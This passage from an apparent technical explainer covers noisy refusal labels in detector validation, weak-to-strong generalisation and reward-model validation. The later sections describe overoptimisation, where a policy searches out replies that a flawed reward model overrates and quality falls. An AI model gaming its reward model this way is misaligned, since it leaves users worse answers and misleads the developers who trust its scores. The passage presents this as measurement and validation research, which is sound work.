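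observed error = q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e = q + (1 − 2q) × e

With q = 10%, a detector with a true error of 2% has an observed error of 11.6%, and one with a true error of 4% has an observed error of 13.2%. The better detector still has the lower observed error, but the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.6. The formula holds for a detector of any capacity, even one that interpolates, because memorising wrong training labels doesn't help it predict independent errors in the validation labels.

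Noisy labels also make the score less precise. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculated how many noisy test examples it takes to match one correctly labelled example, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. With q = 10%, the formula above implies that estimating a true error of 4% takes about five times as many noisy examples as clean ones, and estimating 2% takes about eight times as many. Choosing between two detectors takes about 1.6 times as many, because both are scored against the same wrong labels.

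A few wrong labels can do much more damage when a team sets a threshold to keep false alarms rare. Suppose a team has 3,000 validation prompts labelled harmless, but 30 of them are harmful. A perfect monitor would give those 30 the highest scores. To keep apparent false alarms to 0.1%, the team must set a threshold that only three of the 30 exceed. The monitor would then catch only about a tenth of harmful prompts.

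### Errors that follow a rule

The formula fails when a detector makes the same mistakes as the labels. Suppose a phrase-matching rule labels every hedged refusal as an answer and gets all other replies right. If hedged refusals make up 5% of the data, three detectors might compare as follows:

| Detector | Observed error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies every reply correctly | 5% | 0% |
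| Copies the rule exactly | 0% | 5% |
| Copies the rule and gets another 3% of replies wrong | 3% | 8% |

Validation ranks the perfect detector last, and more validation data with the same labels only makes this more certain. With 20 validation replies, there is a 36% chance that none is a hedged refusal, in which case the first two detectors tie. With 1,000 replies, the detector that copies the rule is almost certain to score highest.

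Greater capacity can make the rule easier to copy. A small detector may be unable to distinguish hedged refusals from blunt ones, while a larger one can separate them and match more of the training labels. Learning the rule, unlike memorising random errors, improves a detector's score on new replies, because the same rule produced the validation labels. The team may therefore see validation error fall smoothly as capacity grows, while the true error rises.

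If the team knows how often its labels are wrong, it can still put limits on a detector's true error. With two classes, the true error is at least the difference between the label error rate and the observed error, and at most their sum. If 10% of labels are wrong and a detector has an observed error of 11.6%, its true error could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%.

### How developers label refusals

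*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three automatic ways to label refusals: searching for phrases, running a classifier trained to recognise them, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge. A typical phrase list, such as the one in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), contains expressions like "I'm unable to" and apologies followed by "but I can't". Human raters usually check only a sample of the labels.

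Three studies compared a phrase list with a trained classifier, using human labels as the standard. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used replies to 50 harmful instructions, and *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 replies from 32 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used replies to XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) instead checked small panels of AI judges.

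| Study | Source of labels | Agreement with humans | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | Phrase list | 68% | Missed 64% of refusals |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | Llama guard model | 86% | Missed 16% of refusals |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | Phrase list | 77.5% | Missed 44% of refusals |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | Trained judge | 90% | Missed 7% of refusals, flagged 12% of answers |
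| Joad and colleagues | Phrase list | 90% | Direction not given |
| Joad and colleagues | WildGuard classifier | 96.3% | Direction not given |
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | Phrase list | 80% | Too many refusals |
| *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | Three AI judges | 90% | All 5 errors were false refusals |
| *Door-in-the-Face Requests* | Two AI judges, where they agreed | 91% | 7 of 8 errors were false refusals |

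The replies differ between studies, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But phrase lists did worse than trained classifiers in all three direct comparisons, and both panels of AI judges tended to label replies as refusals when people didn't. Two sources of labels that each agree with people 90% of the time could therefore lead to different choices of detector.

Phrase lists can miss refusals and can also flag replies that aren't refusals. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that its list missed soft refusals, such as a reply that objects to a stereotype without saying "I cannot". In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a hand check confirmed that 63 of 67 flagged replies were refusals. The other four were long, substantive answers with a listed phrase in the middle. All 54 replies that began with a listed phrase were refusals.

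#### When one class has more errors

Random errors can also reverse a ranking if they are much more common in one class. In the sample from *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the phrase list mislabelled 41 of 94 refusals but only about 4 of 106 answers. Suppose detector A misses 10% of refusals and never flags an answer, while detector B catches every refusal and flags 2% of answers. On that mix of replies, A's true error rate is 4.7% and B's is 1.1%.

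If the labelling errors are random within each class, the expected observed error rate is 23.1% for A and 23.5% for B. Validation therefore favours A, although A makes more than four times as many actual mistakes as B. Missing a refusal barely raises A's observed error rate, because the phrase list had labelled nearly half of the refusals as answers.

A very good score against these labels would be a warning sign. The phrase list was wrong on 22.5% of the replies, so a detector that agreed with the list on 95% of the replies would be wrong on at least 17.5%.

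#### Replies that people disagree about

Annotators disagree about how to label some replies, especially partial refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 96% of replies overall, but most of the replies were clear refusals. Agreement was 97% for refusals, 79% for answers and 49% for partial refusals.

Annotators in the study by Joad and colleagues disagreed on about 11% of replies. Many of these replies asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then offered some help. WildGuard matched 96.3% of the unanimous labels, but only 89.5% of the majority labels on the full set. A team that drops disputed replies from its validation set may remove the ones that would best distinguish its detectors.

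The labels also depend on how refusal is defined. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave an AI judge written criteria that count a reply as a refusal if it stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the usable details. A team that counted such a reply as partial help would get different labels, even if its judge were equally careful.

#### An audit of phrase labels

Mishra and colleagues checked the phrase labels behind their own results by having an external language model read a sample of 264 replies from three models to reworded harmful prompts. The phrase list had labelled 135 of these replies as answers, but only 13 of those gave harmful help. Most of the rest gave partial or sanitised help, or refused without using a listed phrase.

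The reliability of the "refused" labels depended on the kind of prompt. The auditor confirmed all 45 for prompts with altered surface wording and 39 of 45 for jailbreaks, but only 17 of 39 for prompts that wrapped the request in a persuasive argument. In that last group, the models often apologised and then gave partial help. The auditor was an AI judge and may also have made mistakes.

The errors also varied between models. OLMoE-1B-7B often began helpful answers with "As an AI", which the phrase list treated as a refusal, while Qwen2.5-3B refused by steering the user elsewhere. Because of these errors, Mishra and colleagues left both models out of the medians for one of their main tests. In their detection results, part of the apparent advantage of monitors that read activations just before the reply came from refusals that the phrase list had missed.

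### Do strong models copy the errors of weaker labellers?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker one. The researchers used small language models to label data, then trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. The larger models, called students, usually did better than the models that had labelled their data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that repeated some of this work, gives the measure of success as

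gap recovered = (student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller)

Here the ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct labels. A student that copies its labeller perfectly, including its mistakes, recovers none of the gap between the labeller's score and that ceiling.

When the student was much stronger than its labeller, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. It had trained on each example at most once by then, so it was learning general patterns in the labeller's labels, not memorising individual ones. This fall in accuracy can happen far from the interpolation threshold.

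Validating with the weak labeller's own labels made the results worse. On language tasks, using correct labels instead to choose when to stop training recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap. That figure may be slightly too high, because Burns and colleagues chose the best stopping point on the test data.

They also tested linear probes with three kinds of labelling error:

- When the labeller was a probe that used only some of the student's inputs, the student could copy it exactly and did little better.
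- When the labels had random errors and the same accuracy as before, the student did much better than its labels.
- When the labels had both kinds of error, the student did about as well as the labeller had without the random errors. It had filtered out those errors and kept the systematic ones.

Among the language models, however, larger students copied fewer of their labellers' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting each other's errors when training data are limited. A model with enough capacity to copy label errors therefore won't necessarily copy them.

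Simple errors are easier to copy. When the researchers mislabeled the longest prompts, the students picked up the errors much faster. When the prompt included the weak label, the students recovered almost none of the gap. A phrase list's errors are probably closer to these cases than to another language model's mistakes. OpenAI also warned in its summary of the work that future models may find human errors easier to imitate.

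Later theory supports the distinction between errors a student can copy and errors it can't. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, for a class of linear students, the student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of labellers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. A team therefore can't predict how much harm wrong labels will do from the labels' accuracy alone.

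*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a small neural network trained on labels from a linear one. With plenty of data, the student network corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could make it worse. A team that uses the same wrong labels to decide when to stop training may miss the point at which the student starts to get worse.

### Getting labels that can decide

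The most direct remedy is a validation set labelled independently by people who read each whole reply and apply a written definition of refusal, without seeing the phrase list's labels or the detectors' outputs. If an AI judge labels the set instead, it should be unlike the model that labelled the training data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied whether student models gain more when their knowledge differs from their labeller's. By the same reasoning, a judge with different knowledge may catch errors that a similar one would repeat.

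A team that can't afford careful labels for all its data should get them for the validation set first. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) found that labels from users and outside reviewers contained more errors than the best spam filters made, even when the filters were trained on those labels. They considered such labels suitable for training but a problem for evaluation.

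#### Auditing disagreements

When two detectors classify a reply the same way, they are both right or both wrong. The difference between their error rates therefore depends only on the replies where they disagree. In the earlier example, the correct detector and the one that copies the rule disagree on about 50 of 1,000 replies. If experts label those 50, they will find the correct detector right every time, so the team can choose between the two without careful labels for the other 950.

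This method can't find mistakes that both detectors make. Li and Cai similarly prove that disagreements between labellers don't reveal an error they all share. The team should therefore also check a random sample of replies on which the detectors agree, including some that the phrase list labelled as answers. It needs this sample to estimate each detector's overall error.

#### Correcting for errors by class

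A team can also use an audit to estimate the labelling error rate for each class. Let a be the share of refusals that the phrase list labels as answers, and b the share of answers that it labels as refusals. For a given detector, let H be the share of all replies that are refusals it flags, and F the share that are answers it flags. If the labelling errors are random within each class, then

flagged and labelled refusal = (1 − a) × H + b × F

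flagged and labelled answer = a × H + (1 − b) × F

The team can measure both left-hand sides on its existing validation set and solve for H and F. The share of missed refusals is the total share of refusals minus H, and the share of false alarms is F. For detectors A and B above, this would on average recover the true error rates of 4.7% and 1.1%. However, chance errors grow because the solution divides by 1 − a − b, which is 0.53 in that example. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives a related correction for the training loss.

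The correction fails if the errors within a class follow a pattern. For example, if the phrase list mislabels nearly every hedged refusal and almost no blunt ones, a single error rate for all refusals hides the difference. The team would then have to treat hedged refusals as a separate group and label them by hand.

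## Do reward models inherit the problem?

Reward models inherit part of the problem. A large one can fit nearly all of the comparisons it learns from. The usual training loss then keeps pushing the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart, so validation loss often gets worse when developers repeat the data. The main experiments on reward-model size and repeated data show no second descent. Validation can also mislead developers because the reward model that does best on held-out comparisons may not produce the best language model.

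### Learning from one comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual design. Developers take a pretrained language model and give it a final layer that outputs a single number, the reply's score. They train it with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each choice between two replies as a noisy sign of their underlying quality. If replies A and B have scores a and b, then

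probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The loss for one comparison depends only on the gap, which is the preferred reply's score minus the other's:

loss = ln(1 + e^−gap)

Suppose a labeller prefers response A to response B, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's, is 0.8, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If training widens the gap to 3, the probability rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. If the labeller had preferred B, the original scores would give a gap of −0.8 and a loss of 1.17.

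*From Approximation to Emergence* describes training a reward model as logistic regression on the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a score means little by itself. If developers train only the final layer, the regression's inputs are the differences between the two replies' activations, and any offset cancels out, so Cover's count applies directly. A layer with 4,096 weights can fit half of all possible labellings of 8,192 comparisons. Developers usually train the whole network, which can fit far more.

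Some sets of comparisons are impossible for a reward model of any size to fit perfectly. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores for A, B and C can match all three preferences. The same is true when two labellers make opposite choices on the same pair. A dataset with such conflicts therefore has no interpolation threshold.

### Why the loss rises while accuracy holds steady

A reward model fits every comparison when it scores the preferred reply higher in each training pair. No finite scores then minimise the loss, as with a probe that separates its training prompts. For example, doubling both scores for the pair above cuts its loss from 0.37 to 0.18.

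Training pushes the scores of a pair apart in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the rejected response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that this concentrates training on hard pairs. That probability is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred response 0.8 higher than the rejected one, and only 0.05 when it scores it 3 higher. But it is 0.95 when the model scores the preferred response 3 lower, so a mislabelled comparison that contradicts the model has a strong effect on its scores.

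As with probes, this can make the validation loss much worse without changing any ranking. Suppose a reward model ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, and the gap between the two scores is the same size in every pair.

| Size of every gap | Accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.62 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.95 |
| 6 | 70% | 1.80 |

A model that assigns 50% probability to every pair has a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, where the model's confidence of 70% matches its accuracy. At a gap of 6, nearly all of the loss comes from the 30 pairs the model gets confidently wrong.

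A team can fix this by dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on validation data. The division isn't necessary for choosing the highest-scoring reply, which depends only on the order of the scores. It matters when a team trains a language model against the scores and penalises it for moving away from its starting point, because tripling the scores has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third.

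### Repeated passes over the comparisons

Training on each comparison only once goes back at least to OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because one reply could be used in as many as eight separate updates. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update prevented this and improved validation accuracy and loss. Reward models still tended to overfit after the first pass.

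Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, traced the overfitting to rare comparisons. In their simplest example, three replies have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third reply. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third reply's score rises further above the first's, without limit. A language model trained to maximise the score would then learn to give the third reply instead of the better first one.

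A single comparison can outweigh a thousand others only after long training, so stopping early avoids this. Zhu and colleagues proved that after one step of gradient descent from equal scores, each reply's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, that difference would be about 461 for the first reply and 1 for the third.

Their remedy changes the labels during training. After each pass, it replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's predicted probability. They gave the prediction a weight of 0.7. For a pair with a label of 1 and a prediction of 69%, the new label is

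0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.78

The loss for that pair is now lowest at a score gap of about 1.3 instead of at infinity. When a pair is rare, its scores hardly move while its label drifts towards 0.5 (a tie), whereas a common pair's scores approach their proper values before its label has changed much.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while with the new method validation loss kept falling. A language model trained against the ordinary reward model improved and then got worse, but one trained against the new reward model kept improving. The new method still requires early stopping, because it would fully converge only when every reply received the same score. On a second dataset, which consisted of summaries, repeated passes barely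 lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy, yet the language models trained against the two reward models differed significantly in quality.

#### Newer results disagree

The advice to make only one pass over the data has not held everywhere, but two projects from 2025 followed it. *Command A*, a report on a commercial language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models saw the same data a second time. Its reward model was therefore trained for one pass over about 4 million comparisons, followed by a separate stage with 350,000 better ones. The training also used soft labels, with 0.999 for the most trusted comparisons and 0.5 for ties. With a label of 0.999, the loss is lowest when the scores of the two responses differ by about 6.9, whereas with a label of 1 it keeps falling as the gap grows. *HelpSteer3*, a dataset of human feedback, was also used to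 train a reward model for one pass, and validation loss was lowest after 80 of the 94 steps.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *RewardBench 2* after training 120 reward models for one, two or three passes over the training data. They kept the best model for each combination of starting model and training data, and 8 of these 18 had made two passes. They picked those models by their scores on the benchmark itself, so the result shows that a second pass can help, but not that it usually does. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reported that accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly even after five passes.

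These results are easier to reconcile if accuracy and loss respond differently to repeated passes over the training data, as they do in the table above. The studies also differ in their data, learning rates and starting models, so a number of passes that worked in one may not work elsewhere.

#### Is there a second descent?

None of these studies found a second descent in a reward model as either training passes or model size increased. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the widest size sweep in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, training reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons. Results changed smoothly with size. Models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data beyond that. Training for four passes instead of one made no difference to the quality of the replies that a reward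 model selected, but one pass over four times as much data did much better.

These experiments could easily have missed a peak. The smallest reward model that Gao and colleagues plotted had over 30 parameters per comparison. They excluded two smaller ones whose accuracy was close to chance, so any peak at small sizes may lie below the range they plotted. Most other studies made one to five passes over the training data, whereas the image networks with the clearest double descent made thousands. A proper test would vary the size of the reward model, train each one until it fits every consistent comparison, and repeat this with a known share of wrong labels.

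### How accurate can a reward model be?

People often disagree about which reply is better, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If labellers choose independently, a perfect reward model, which always picks the more popular reply, would match an individual label between 72.6% and 83.6% of the time. The lower figure applies if labellers are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and the higher one applies if they split about 84 to 16 on every pair.

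To check whether its reward models had learned the tastes of particular people, the InstructGPT team divided its labellers into five groups and held out one at a time. The models were 72.4% accurate on the labellers whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% accurate on the held-out groups, so they had learned mostly shared preferences. Validation accuracy can't show whether 72.4% is close to the best possible accuracy or well short of it.

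Some kinds of disagreement do more harm than others. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and added noise that was strongest for replies of similar quality. This flipped 33.6% of the labels, yet the benefit of more data still followed the same curve, with a slightly looser fit. By contrast, reward models performed poorly when Malik and colleagues flipped preferences in the training data. Flipping a near-tie probably does less damage because the wrong reply is almost as good as the right one. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also found that reward models learned faster and generalised better from reliable comparisons than from ambiguous or unreliable ones.

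### Optimising against the chosen reward model

After validation, developers use a reward model to select or improve a language model's replies. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its replies score higher. Both methods search for high-scoring replies, so they also find ones that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the search goes so far that the replies get worse.

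Gao and colleagues measured this by having a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of replies, instead of paying for new human labels. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the resulting replies with the gold model.

They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it as

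KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gain in gold score well:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 replies per prompt. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, after about 24 million replies. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there.

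The best-of-n curve was proposed from results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and α and β changed roughly with the logarithm of the models' size. In reinforcement learning, α barely depended on size, so the benefit came through β. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

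Aouad and colleagues extended this work by asking how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, true quality varies normally between replies with a standard deviation of σ, and M is the number of comparisons. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the most favourable case, then

largest possible gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2M))

Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly, from 4.7σ with 30,000 comparisons to 5.2σ with 300,000. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, though ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models.

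### Why this is not double descent

A double descent curve compares trained models that differ in capacity, data or training time. An overoptimisation curve uses one trained reward model throughout and varies how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The reward model's score on a fixed validation set is therefore the same at every point on the overoptimisation curve.

The causes differ too. The double descent peak comes from unstable weights, while overoptimisation needs only a reward model with errors, because a search for high-scoring replies tends to select those whose scores are too high. Even a small reward model that is far from fitting its training data can cause overoptimisation.

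Random errors alone don't explain why the curve falls. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent normal noise with a third of the true quality's variance. On average, three-quarters of any gain in score is then real, so true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall requires some other kind of error, such as errors that grow among unusual replies. A policy can also get worse in this way when developers train it directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted that case.

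Validation loss does not reliably predict which reward models will resist overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), small differences in loss between reward models of the same size did not predict robustness. The model with the highest loss avoided overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did not. Validation loss may therefore help in choosing training settings, but not in choosing among models trained with the same settings.

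### Does validation accuracy predict the trained policy?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy by training ten reward models, each with a different share of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true standard for the other nine and measured how much of the achievable gain in quality a policy lost by using the wrong reward model.

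Reward model accuracy predicted the ranking of the resulting policies only moderately well. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. The most informative test pairs contained a middling reply and a poor one for best-of-n, but a very good reply and a middling one for PPO, which pushes the policy harder.

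#### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores as well as on how the scores rank replies. Suppose a policy nearly always writes one of two replies to a prompt, which score 0.50 and 0.51, and almost never writes a third, which scores −1. The ranking may be perfect, but training will barely push the policy towards the better of its two usual replies.

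Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this by reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among replies that the policy is likely to write. They proved that as this variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth, this minimum time rises tenfold. Multiplying all the scores by 3 would raise the variance ninefold without adding information, so they put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

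Their main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong reward model as the true standard. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from other models. They also built one that ranked replies perfectly but compressed the gaps between their scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own replies | Accuracy, other models' replies |
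|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other replies | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true standard itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with a perfect ranking but compressed gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, training on one imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true standard. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the deliberately compressed model, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy doesn't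 always relate to improvement in this way.

Among four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in that model's own scores but not the best policies, because the model was inaccurate. With longer training, policies trained on imperfect reward models also stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse. The best reward model depended on the starting policy.

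#### A benchmark that predicts one use better than the other

Malik and colleagues built their benchmark, RewardBench 2, from 1,865 prompts, most of them new. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 replies on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The correlation between benchmark scores and results on these tasks was 0.87.

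Benchmark scores were less useful for choosing a reward model for PPO. Across 17 reward models, very low scores went with worse policies, but suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models produced poor policies because they had started from a different language model than the policy had, or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

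Other papers give more reason to doubt average scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. This is compatible with a high correlation over 113 models of very different quality, because such a correlation can be high even when the best few are ranked wrongly. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict policy quality better than its average does.

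The studies also disagree about whether test replies should come from the policy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other replies but low accuracy on the policy's own trained policies poorly. When Wen and colleagues took all their test replies from the policy's starting model, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, whereas Razin and colleagues' were trained on different replies. Testing on the policy's own replies is probably more useful when the candidates were trained on different replies.

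### Choosing a validation measure

To choose a reward model for ranking replies, a team should measure the quality of the replies each candidate picks. The team samples n replies to each held-out prompt from the language model it will use, with the same n as in deployment, and asks independent judges to compare the picks wherever the candidates differ. Accuracy at choosing the best of several replies is a substitute that takes less work to measure. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. But a test with 16 replies reaches a KL divergence of only 1.8, compared with 5.9 for 1,000 replies, so it doesn't test for overoptimisation at larger n.

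To choose a reward model for training a policy, a team can use accuracy to rule out poor candidates, then narrow the list further using accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own replies. The team should then do short training runs with the remaining candidates, starting from the actual policy. Judges should score copies of the policy saved at several distances from the starting point, because a reward model that improves the policy quickly may also make it decline sooner. These runs don't test longer training or other starting policies.

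Validation loss is useful mainly when a team needs the probabilities themselves, for example to make soft labels. The team should rescale the candidates' scores before comparing their losses.

Neither kind of test can reveal an error that the judges share with the original labellers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that training and evaluation both usually rely on human approval, so they tend to fail together. If labellers prefer confident answers even when they are wrong, the reward model learns to favour them, the policy learns to write them, and judges with the same preference give the policy a high score. A team can expose some of these errors with tasks whose answers it can check independently, such as mathematics or coding.
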